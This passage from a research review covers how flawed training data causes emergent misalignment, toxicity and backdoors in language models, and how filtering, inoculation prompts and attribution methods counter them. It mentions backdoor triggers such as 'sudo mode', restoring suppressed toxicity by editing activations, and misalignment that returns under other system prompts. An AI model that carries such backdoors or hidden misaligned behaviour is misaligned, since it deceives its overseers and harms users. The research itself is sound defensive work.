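It is hard to say how much of this success comes from attribution. The two filters in the table delete the data they select, while IF-Guide penalizes it, so the methods differ in both how they select data and what they do with it. Penalizing the tokens that a toxicity classifier selects would be a fairer baseline. The target texts also came from a separate part of the same benchmark as the test prompts. On two other benchmarks, IF-Guide reduced the share of prompts that led to toxic output by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1, but RAD did better. IF-Guide did better than RAD when toxicity was measured with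 a classifier for subtler forms, such as stereotypes. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, this classifier flagged output for 23.0% of prompts with IF-Guide, compared with 27.8% with RAD and 56.3% for the untreated model.

IF-Guide also seems to suppress the trait rather than prevent the model from learning it. Coalson and colleagues computed a concept direction for toxicity and subtracted it from the activations. This lowered toxicity in the ordinary model but made the model trained with IF-Guide produce toxic continuations for every prompt. The result is in tension with their conclusion that the method prevents models from learning toxic representations, and it suggests that someone with access to the weights could restore the behavior.

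Scoring a billion tokens with Llama 3.2 1B would take 145 hours on one H100 processor. Using lower numerical precision and having Pythia-160M choose the tokens for larger models reduced this to 7.5 hours. The choice of scoring model changed the share of toxic prompts by at most 4.5 percentage points. Coalson and colleagues still consider the method impractical for commercial models trained on trillions of tokens.

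### Rewriting text and adding better text

Rewriting an example can remove its flaw and keep the useful part, but it can also teach the model things that nobody intended. He et al. weakened a chatbot's safety just by turning harmless answers into lists.

O'Brien and colleagues got similarly disappointing results from training models on false information. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite their documents on dangerous biology with incorrect facts, making the errors subtle in one version and blatant in another. They mixed these documents into the last phase of pretraining, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge of the subject further. The false documents brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess on multiple-choice tests, and that documents rewritten separately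 don't teach a consistent false belief.

Adding new text has worked better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AIs behaving badly. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text without most discussion of AI. For two more, they added about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories, to ordinary web text. In one version's documents, AIs in high-stakes situations chose the misaligned action, and in the other's they chose the aligned action.

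The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The team had written documents about the situations in 2,671 of them and held back the rest.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

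Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence for harm from bad examples is weaker. Random choice would give 50%, so the rise in misaligned choices from 45% to 51% may only mean that a slight preference for the aligned action disappeared. The rate didn't rise on the other questions.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on added documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The added text lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers don't need to retrain from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost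 as well after post-training (15.2% misaligned choices, against 13.2% for adding them throughout).

Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of how an AI would act. The added documents also didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the models on narrow, flawed data.

### Training on flawed data without spreading the flaw

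A company that sells fine-tuning can't always delete or rewrite its customers' data, but it can change the prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts. For example, if some of the code in a dataset passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, they request code that does this. They remove the request at test time. In four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behavior and still learned most of the intended skill.

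This is plausibly because the prompt already explains the flaw, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the prompt. Betley's team saw the same effect when users in the training data asked for insecure code and gave a reason. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts that bring out the behavior more strongly before fine-tuning protect better, which gives developers a simple way to choose a prompt.

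Kaczér and colleagues compared this method with others that a fine-tuning service could apply to any customer's data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, about 5,400 examples of each. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
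| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Adding the evil vector during training | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% |
| 5% random safe data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% selected safe data | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Each number comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The inoculation prompt removed only a third to a half of the misalignment here, but more in a model with 32 billion parameters.

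The drift penalty, known as a KL penalty, grows as the model's predicted probabilities move away from those of the original model. It penalizes useful changes as well as harmful ones. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0 to 1%. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic task, the penalty didn't hurt performance.

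Adding the evil vector to the activations during training removes the pressure to learn the trait, but it failed badly with reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model normally improved from 66% to 91% on school math, but its score fell to 38% with the vector at the strength used above.

Random safe data made more of the answers incoherent as its share grew. Kaczér and colleagues therefore selected examples that a misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one. Their score for a safe example $d$ is

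$$s_d=\frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}(d)-L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

where $\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps examples with a tiny aligned loss from dominating. Many of the top examples were refusals, which also increased incoherent answers, so the team filtered them out. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset that the defense was meant for. The method therefore works without knowing which customer examples are at fault, and it reduced misalignment by about 94% on average. An attribution method that needs a gradient for every customer example would have to improve on that.

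The added data does not fix the original flaw, however. The model trained on insecure code with selected safe data still gave flawed answers to 52.8% of coding questions, about the same as without any defense. Kaczér and colleagues count this as success because they want customers to be able to teach a model unusual behavior, but a customer who had included the insecure code by accident would not want this result.

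Broad misalignment can also return after it seems to be gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training with such a prompt reduces misalignment in standard tests, but the models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a benign one. The training apparently linked the misaligned behavior to more contexts than the one described in the training prompt.

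### Choosing an intervention

The main task with mislabeled data is to confirm the error. Correct examples can also have high influence scores, so someone has to read at least a sample. If the rejected answer in a preference pair is acceptable, reversing the label is the best repair. If neither answer is acceptable, or if the flawed item is a single answer with no alternative, the developer should delete it. If one annotator or grading rule produced most of the errors, it makes sense to relabel or delete everything from that source, including examples with low influence scores.

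When data is flawed but useful, the right method depends on the flaw. If the model may keep the narrow habit and only its spread is a problem, mixing in about 5% selected safe data should be tried first. It takes little computation and did the least damage to learning in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. If the model shouldn't acquire the habit at all, an inoculation prompt is an option, provided developers test the result under many system prompts, not only the default. Loss masking or a penalty suits a flaw confined to a few words, such as insults in otherwise ordinary web text. The penalty is stronger, but developers need to check that the model remains fluent, and applying it to a finished base model is safer than using it from the start of training.

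Developers should mostly keep data that the model needs for a capability. Adding text that shows the desired behavior can offset the data's side effects, and token-level filtering can remove a harmful passage and keep the rest of the document. A drift penalty is a poor choice when the task is far from anything the model has done before. When the capability itself is dangerous, such as knowledge of how to make pathogens more infectious, a developer who controls pretraining should instead filter the text out before training begins. A keyword list and a small classifier may be enough to find that text without attribution.

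## Checking whether an attribution is right

Deleting, relabeling or penalizing data helps only if the influence scores have picked out the right data. The most direct check is a retraining test, in which researchers change the data according to the scores, train again and see whether the behavior changes as predicted. A thorough test has six steps:

1. Train some models on all the data and others on the data without the highest-scoring examples.
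2. Train more models without the same number of randomly chosen examples.
3. Repeat the removal with cheap rankings, such as a word search, a harmfulness classifier and a language model that judges each example.
4. Repeat every run with several random seeds and data orders.
5. Measure the behavior on prompts that played no part in the scoring.
6. Measure general ability, and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

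Random removal shows how much of the change comes from having less data. Less data also means fewer training steps, so Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant, which made almost no difference to their results. The rankings that take little compute show whether the gradients were worth computing. New prompts are needed because the scores may fit only the particular questions that defined the target. Without the last step, a model that refuses everything would count as a success, because it never gives a harmful answer.

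Removing the highest-scoring examples may change nothing even if the scores are right, because training data is often redundant. Researchers can then remove a larger share, remove the lowest-scoring examples instead, or train only on examples from one part of the ranking.

### How many responses and training runs

Suppose that removing some data lowers the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 7%. If each of two models gives $n$ independent answers and the rate is about $p$, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $d$ (80% power), using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. For this, $d$ must be at least $1.96+0.84=2.8$ standard errors, which gives

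$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With $p=0.10$ and $d=0.03$, this comes to about 1,570 responses per model. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

Many studies use far fewer answers. Vetter and colleagues measured misalignment by collecting 30 answers to each of eight questions, or 240 per model. At a misalignment rate of 25%, even 240 independent answers would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. That was sufficient for comparing misaligned models with models trained on sound advice, because the two groups' rates differed by more than 16 points. But 240 answers would be too few to detect a 5-point drop after some data has been removed.

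Answers to the same question also tend to be similar, so they carry less information than independent answers. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 30 answers per question and a $\rho$ of 0.2, for example, the factor would be 6.8, and 240 answers would be worth about 35 independent ones. Comparing the two models question by question recovers some of the lost information, because each question's difficulty affects both models. Adding new questions usually helps more than adding answers to the old ones.

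Training runs vary too, and more answers from the same model can't average this out. If the rate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs with identical settings, each dataset needs at least

$$R\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. When $\sigma$ and $d$ are both 3 points, that means 16 runs per dataset, however many answers each model gives. Paulo and colleagues used four seeds and three data orders, 12 runs in all, which can reliably reveal a drop of 5 points if $\sigma$ is no more than about 4 points. Vetter and colleagues used one fixed seed throughout.

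### Finding planted examples

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers often mix known bad examples into harmless data and check whether a method ranks them at the top. This test has a known answer, but it is weaker evidence than retraining that the method finds causes, because a toxicity classifier can pass it without any information about the model. The test also counts every harmless-looking example near the top as an error, even though such examples can change behavior, as He and colleagues showed with lists and math problems. Finally, it treats the planted examples as equally important, when some may contribute much more than others.

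### The negative results of 2024

Li, Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on tests of this kind in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral chat models with 7 billion parameters, then compared two approximations of the influence function (LiSSA and DataInf) with two other methods, a gradient score without curvature and RepSim, which compares the model's activations on two texts.

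The harmful-data test used training sets that mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones. Attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on the original Llama, 0.48% after training on harmless examples alone, and 90.48% after training on a mixture, so the 20 examples clearly caused harm as a group. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked example for a harmful answer from Llama was one of the 20.

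| Harmful and harmless examples | No curvature | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 60 | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 230 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

(The paper's description of the set-up gives 120 and 240 harmless examples for the larger mixtures, but its results give 60 and 230.)

In the largest mixture, a random guess would have been right 8% of the time. Two of the gradient methods did far worse, so something must have consistently pushed harmless examples to the top. One possible reason is gradient length, which dot products don't correct for. RepSim was much better at choosing the top example, but it would have made a poor filter because its 20 highest-ranked examples included only about half of the harmful ones for Llama and 16.1% for Mistral.

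In a second task, methods had to match a test example to training examples of the same class, such as sentences expressing the same emotion. For Llama, RepSim's top choice was right 88.5% of the time on emotions, compared with 33.2% for the best gradient method. On arithmetic problems, every method scored at least 98%. The third task was to find training examples with the same backdoor trigger as the test example, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that unlocks harmful answers. For Llama, the gradient methods were right 72 to 73% of the time when the data contained one trigger, but 26 to 43% of the time when it contained five. RepSim was right every time with five triggers.

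Li and colleagues retrained models only in the second task, using the examples each method had selected. RepSim's selections produced better models for emotions and grammar, but not for arithmetic. Li and colleagues did not test whether removing the examples that any method identified as the source of harmful answers would make a model safer.

They offer three explanations for the failures. The first is that the curvature correction has almost no effect. If the Hessian $H$ has curvature in only a few of its many directions, they argue, then adding the damping $\lambda$ makes its inverse nearly proportional to the identity matrix:

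$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

If the damping is much larger than the curvature, the curvature can be ignored, and the influence function ranks examples as the plain dot product does. This would explain why methods with and without curvature often gave similar results, but only where the damping was heavy. The approximation fails in any direction where the curvature is much larger than the damping. With a curvature of 9.9 and damping of 0.1, the gradient should be multiplied by 1/(9.9 + 0.1) = 0.1, but ignoring the curvature gives 1/0.1 = 10. These directions matter most because training gradients tend to lie along them.

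The second explanation is that the formula assumes fine-tuning has converged, but nobody can tell when it has. As training went on, the gradient methods had low and unstable accuracy, while RepSim's accuracy stayed high.

The third explanation, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that changes in a model's parameters do not necessarily match changes in its behavior. Training Llama on harmless examples and training it on harmful ones moved the parameters equally far, by 0.13, but the attack success rate rose by 0.24 points with the harmless examples and 90.71 with the harmful ones. This comparison uses only the length of the parameter change, whereas the influence formula also depends on its direction, through the product with $\nabla_\theta\phi$, so it can predict very different effects for two equally long changes.

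Later work supports some of the criticism but not its overall conclusion. Paulo and colleagues also found that curvature added little, but their scores predicted how misalignment would change after retraining. Filtering data with Reddy and colleagues' method made four models harder to attack than removing data at random did. Both teams built their targets from many answers, while Li and colleagues traced one answer at a time. This may explain why the training example DataInf ranked highest for a numbered list of insider trading steps was a numbered list of ways to recycle paper.

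### DATE-LM and the simple baselines

The *DATE-LM* benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University and two other universities, tests attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering unsafe data and tracing facts.

Gradient methods did poorly at choosing fine-tuning data in one study. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples selected from 200,000 to improve its score on one of three ability tests. Both LESS and plain gradient cosine similarity scored below the average of three random selections on all three tests, while using 11 times as much computation. Some of these differences were tiny, and the random selections differed from one another by up to 1.5 points.

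To test filtering, the team added fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless conversations. The unsafe examples came from ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. A harder version also included 66 to 121 safe answers to unsafe prompts, mostly refusals. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three sources. The last four methods in the table used Llama 3.1 8B.

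| Method | Without added safe answers | With added safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

The added safe answers hardly affected the classifiers, but the attribution methods often flagged them as unsafe. A contrast with safe answers might have helped these methods, as it did for He and colleagues. EK-FAC took too much compute to run on the 8-billion-parameter model, but on a 1-billion-parameter Llama it scored 0.609 without the added safe answers and 0.334 with them. A good classifier is the better tool for a developer who only wants to find openly unsafe text.

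The choice of target mattered even more. These scores used reference answers from the unsafe datasets as targets. When the team instead used unsafe answers from a small Pythia model, the score for LESS on XSTest-Response fell from 0.724 to 0.006, no better than chance. This is a serious weakness because a developer investigating a new fault starts with the model's own answers. But it may not apply to contrasts like the one Paulo and colleagues built from a model's own answers.

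The ranking of the methods changed when the team removed the top 30 examples and retrained. The next table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with unsafe requests when the training data did not include the added safe answers.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and unsafe examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Harmless examples only | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
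| 30 removed by activation similarity | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| 30 removed by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |

Activation similarity found the unsafe examples almost perfectly, much more reliably than LESS did. Yet in all three cases, removing the examples that LESS ranked highest produced a safer model than removing those that activation similarity ranked highest. One would expect this if some unsafe examples affect the model's behavior more than others and LESS is better at finding those.

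The individual results are too noisy to prove that LESS works better than the other methods. Removing unsafe examples by activation similarity seems to have raised compliance on JailbreakBench by 14 points. On ToxicChat, removing only 30 of the 97 unsafe examples seems to have worked better than removing all of them. The percentages are consistent with tests of 30 prompts each for ToxicChat and JailbreakBench and 10 for XSTest-Response, with five answers per prompt. By the formula above, if the answers are independent, 150 of them can reliably reveal a difference of about 16 points at a rate near 50%, and 50 can reveal a difference of 28 points. The reference sets used for scoring were the same sizes as the test sets, so the same prompts may have been used for both. The comparison also doesn't include removing examples at random. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single number,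 because LESS gave the lowest compliance rate in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

A similar example comes from FTRACE, an older benchmark for tracing facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 placed 86.6% of the texts that stated the facts among its top 50 results, compared with 3.6% for LESS. But removing the texts that LESS chose did more to make the model forget the facts. The model still gave the right fact 39.3% of the time after retraining without BM25's top 10 texts, compared with 29.3% after retraining without LESS's top 10.

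The team also built a version in which word matching helps less. They chose 20 entities and consistently replaced each with a wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft, in half of its training examples. On this version, gradient cosine similarity found 62.6% of the relevant examples for the same Llama model, about as many as activation similarity (62.5%) and twice as many as BM25 (31.3%).

### Judges and small question sets

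Even a well-controlled retraining test is unreliable if it measures the behavior poorly. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research on human-like failures of AI, such as deception and sycophancy, makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. They point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10. They also criticize the common practice of using a language model to judge the answers without checking its judgments well enough.

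Grading the same answers again under different rules showed how much the judging matters. A common rule counts an answer as misaligned if the judge scores it below 30 out of 100. For a model trained on bad legal advice, this rule gave a misalignment rate of 26.87%. Also counting scores of exactly 30 raised the rate to 42.00%, so about 15% of the answers must have scored exactly 30. For another model, changing both the judge and the boundary rule moved the rate from 3.7% to 12.9%.

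Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, removed the dependence on the boundary, and both rules then gave 32.71% for the legal model. The results still depend on the judge, so percentages from studies with different judges aren't comparable, and Gupta and colleagues recommend treating them as relative measures. A retraining test can make relative comparisons by using the same judge and rule for every model. Paulo and colleagues also checked that moving their threshold slightly didn't change their conclusions, and that their judge's scores correlated at about 0.9 with another model's, though the two models could still share errors.

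A judge's agreement with human graders can also be misleading if the test is flawed. DeceptionBench, a test of deception, reports 97.1% agreement between its judge and human graders. Gupta and colleagues read its 150 scenarios and found that in 27, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that would have made the answer deceptive. One prompt asks the model to show tax officials a donation certificate without saying that it is fake.

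In their other experiment, which concerns the control group, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular but harmless tastes in areas such as art and music, and judged 5.88% of its coherent answers misaligned. Another model, trained on 200 harmless answers about topics such as manure and stool samples, reached 4.52%. Kaczér and colleagues had measured about 4% after training on insecure code. Some misalignment may therefore come from unusual training data in general, and anyone who attributes it to the security holes in the code would need to rule this out.

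This experiment is limited because it used only eight questions, the kind of small set that Gupta and colleagues criticize, and a different model from the one that Kaczér and colleagues trained on code. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't seem to have the same effect. When Vetter and colleagues trained four models on sound medical, legal and security advice, at most 0.42% of answers were misaligned, compared with 17 to 35% after training on harmful advice in the same fields.

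Gupta and colleagues argue that early evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as researchers don't present it as settled. This is their answer to the objection that demanding strong evidence can delay action against serious risks, as it did with tobacco. They also say strict standards need not stifle exploratory work, because researchers only need to label it as exploratory. They accept words such as "deception" as useful shorthand if each study defines them in measurable terms. They want researchers who make causal claims to intervene and to test other explanations, as a retraining test with proper controls does.

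A study also needs more precision when the effect is smaller. A different threshold is unlikely to close a gap as large as the one Betley's team found after training on insecure code. But retraining tests often look for changes of only a few points, where the choice of judge or a lucky training run can decide the result.

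## Which fine-tuning examples cause emergent misalignment

Early studies of emergent misalignment treated each flawed dataset as a single cause. Paulo and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group EleutherAI, asked whether all the flawed examples in a dataset contribute equally, and whether the same ones matter to different models. They used three sets of wrong or unsafe advice that Wang and colleagues had generated, about cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 examples from each. Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, taken after supervised fine-tuning. Their judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned before training on the bad advice, and over 40% as misaligned afterwards.

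### Removing a fifth of the advice

If every example contributed equally, removing any fifth of the data would have the same effect. The table gives approximate results for career advice, from 12 training runs per dataset. The influence scores come from EK-FAC.

| Removed from the training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
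| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | 47% |

By the earlier calculation, 12 runs may be barely enough to detect a five-point drop. The gap of almost 15 points between removing the most and the least influential fifth of the examples is more convincing, and the other two datasets showed the same ordering. Neither an example's length nor the model's loss on it predicted much.

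WildGuard classified every example as unsafe, so the researchers had to rank the examples by its underlying probabilities, which they acknowledge were not calibrated for this purpose.

### Why low influence does not mean harmless

The 60% misalignment rate mentioned earlier came from training on the most influential 5% of the data, and the 20% rate came from training on the least influential 5%. Each subset had only 295 examples. A random 5% made the model slightly more misaligned than the full dataset did, even though training on it took about 18 updates of 16 examples each, compared with 369 for the full dataset.

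Training on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. This is weak evidence about the examples' effect, because 59 examples provide only four updates and the learning rate took ten to reach its full value. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the usual misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced barely any.

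They also divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on each tenth separately, to test whether the results came only from a few extreme examples at either end, with little difference among the rest. Misalignment mostly rose from each tenth to the next. Compared with training on a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 points lower for the lowest tenth and about 20 points higher for the highest.

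Removing the least influential examples increases misalignment, even though training on them alone also causes it. Both can happen because an example's influence is relative to the rest of the data. Suppose a model's misalignment is the average severity of the advice it learned from, with 0 for a model that has seen none. If half the examples have a severity of 9 and half a severity of 3, the model ends up at 6. Removing the milder half raises it to 9, but training on the milder half alone still moves the model from 0 to 3. The influence scores measure the effect of removing examples, because the researchers computed them on a model that was already misaligned.

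This picture also suggests that deleting a random share of the bad advice does little, while correcting it should help. Epifano (2026) tested this in *Correct, Don't Delete* by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with as many ordinary conversations. Of the model's coherent answers, 28.5% were misaligned. Deleting a random half of the bad advice lowered the rate to 26.3%, while replacing the same half with correct answers to the same questions lowered it to 14.1%.

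Adding correct answers to new questions also lowered the misalignment rate, though less than correcting the flawed examples did. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, compared with 26.8% when he only deleted the bad advice and 19.5% when he corrected it instead. He trained each version only three times, and the advantage of correcting the original examples was statistically clear in one set of three runs but not in a second.

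### Influence compared with harmfulness

Paulo and colleagues tested WildGuard on the easier task of recognizing bad advice in the even mixture of good and bad advice described earlier. WildGuard did this almost perfectly, and EK-FAC did less well. The paper says WildGuard could change the misalignment rate as well as EK-FAC could, but also that EK-FAC could "filter data better".

The appendix supports only a slight advantage for EK-FAC over WildGuard. Both rankings worked well when the researchers trained on 20% of the mixture. The 20% that either method ranked lowest caused no misalignment, and the 20% it ranked highest caused more than a random 20%. When the researchers instead removed the highest-ranked 20% and trained on the rest, using EK-FAC's ranking produced slightly less misaligned models than using WildGuard's.

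If this small difference is real, EK-FAC must have removed examples that contributed more to the misalignment, because it produced a less misaligned model while leaving more bad advice in the data. Everything WildGuard removed was bad advice, compared with 96% of what EK-FAC removed, so bad advice made up 37.5% of the remaining data after filtering by WildGuard and 38.5% after filtering by EK-FAC. *Bergson* (2026), which describes the software used in the study, summarizes an earlier version of the work more cautiously, as on par with WildGuard and in some cases better.

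Rosser and Lee found that judging examples by their content worked clearly better. They mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, used each method to choose half of the mixture to remove, and retrained on the rest.

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
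| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC did only 1.8 points better than random removal, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 800 answers per model. The two studies' results are compatible, though, because the researchers removed different amounts of data. Rosser and Lee removed as many examples as there were bad ones, so a judge that recognized every bad example could eliminate the cause. Paulo and colleagues removed at most 40% of the bad advice, so it mattered which examples they chose. The table also shows that the method based on activation shifts removed slightly less of the risky advice than EK-FAC did but reduced misalignment much more, which is some evidence that examples differ in influence.

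Epifano tested attribution by deleting groups of 685 examples and retraining the model after each deletion. He then checked whether the groups' influence scores predicted how much less likely the model became to give 71 misaligned answers. On the ten groups he used to develop the methods, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.87. On 20 new random groups, its correlation was −0.05, and no method did convincingly better than random scores.

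This failure is weaker evidence against attribution than it looks. Even the labels marking which examples were bad had a correlation of only 0.04, although the bad advice certainly caused the misalignment. The random groups all contained about the same amount of bad advice, so there was little difference between them for any method to predict. The target was also narrow, since 67 of its 71 answers were to one question about gender roles. The result still shows how misleading it can be to test a method on the groups used to tune it.

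Epifano's other comparison, which is more useful to a developer, tested different ways of choosing 685 examples to correct before retraining. The misalignment rate was 25.1% after correcting the examples that the gradient method ranked highest, 24.8% after correcting randomly chosen bad advice, and 22.3% after correcting the examples that a language model judged most harmful. Of the gradient method's 685 choices, 159 were harmless conversations. Scoring the data with all the attribution methods took almost 12 hours on an H100 processor, while the language model judge cost a few dollars.

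A content judge is therefore the better first tool for a dataset that mixes good and bad examples. The case for influence scores is strongest when all the examples are bad and the goal is to find the worst ones. Even then, WildGuard may be too weak a baseline. When Epifano corrected the quarter of the bad medical advice that his judge rated most harmful, misalignment was 3.5 points lower than when he corrected a random quarter. The advantage was 2.2 points for a Gemma model, and there was none for financial advice.

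### Disagreement between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every case, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth. But the examples in those fifths differed from model to model.

The researchers compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. On car advice, rankings from most pairs of different models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. On career and educational advice, some pairs had negative correlations, so examples that ranked high for one model tended to rank low for the other.

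These correlations compare estimates, so two models could disagree simply because the method works poorly on one of them. To check this, the researchers also filtered Olmo's training data with scores from other models. Most of these scores worked to some extent, but Olmo's own generally produced the largest gap between removing the most and the least influential examples. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also generally showed the largest gap when their training data was filtered with their own scores. At least some of the disagreement therefore reflects real differences in how models respond to the same data.

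Scores didn't reliably transfer better between models of the same family, and some of the best transferred scores for Llama and Qwen models came from other families. Transfer also didn't depend on size in any simple way. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the scores from the 14-billion-parameter model transferred best to the 7-billion-parameter one, but produced only half the gap that the smaller model's own scores did. According to Epifano, an earlier version of the study had also found poor transfer between sizes.

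This limits when a developer can score data with a small model and use the scores for a large one. That worked in the SafeTulu experiment, but the filter there only had to pick out a large share of a varied dataset. Ranking thousands of similar pieces of bad advice requires finer distinctions, so a developer should score them with the model that will be trained.

### What the influential examples have in common

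Ratings of the advice's content only partly explained its influence. A language model rated how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the answer sounded. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence.

The appendix shows the ten most influential and ten least influential career examples, which give some idea of what the ratings capture. One of the most influential tells a mobile developer interested in research to wait for NASA to offer them a job as lead scientist. Another recommends explaining a three-year career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Among the least influential, one points a software engineer with 14 years of experience to a beginners' course, and another gives an aspiring salesperson mostly reasonable suggestions, such as practicing sales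 pitches with friends.

Other examples don't fit this pattern. One of the most influential tells an aspiring copywriter to skip courses and just start writing, while one of the least influential tells an aspiring farmer to skip formal education and just start planting. It is hard to say why the first should do more to make a model malicious.

Absurd advice may also score high for misalignment partly because the researchers' judge rated each answer only for alignment, not coherence, so a nonsensical answer could count as misaligned. When Wang and colleagues excluded such answers, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a measure of emergent misalignment has to separate real changes in behavior from loss of ability, and to include behavior outside the training domain.

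The second requirement is also a problem for the bad-advice study. Over a third of its test questions ask for practical help in risky situations, such as what to do about a pan of burning oil, and one asks what a software developer should do about a threatening manager. A model that has learned to give bad advice will fail many of these without having become more broadly malicious. Training on the least influential fifth of examples also reduced bad advice within the training domain, from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of the influence scores' success may therefore come from finding the examples that best teach the narrow task. That can't explain all of their success, because the scores also transferred to questions about the model's worldview.

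### The task and its difficulty

An example's influence may also depend on the task it asks the model to do. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated task from topic by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They trained models on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations at a time, using 4,100 examples, and tested them on all 12.

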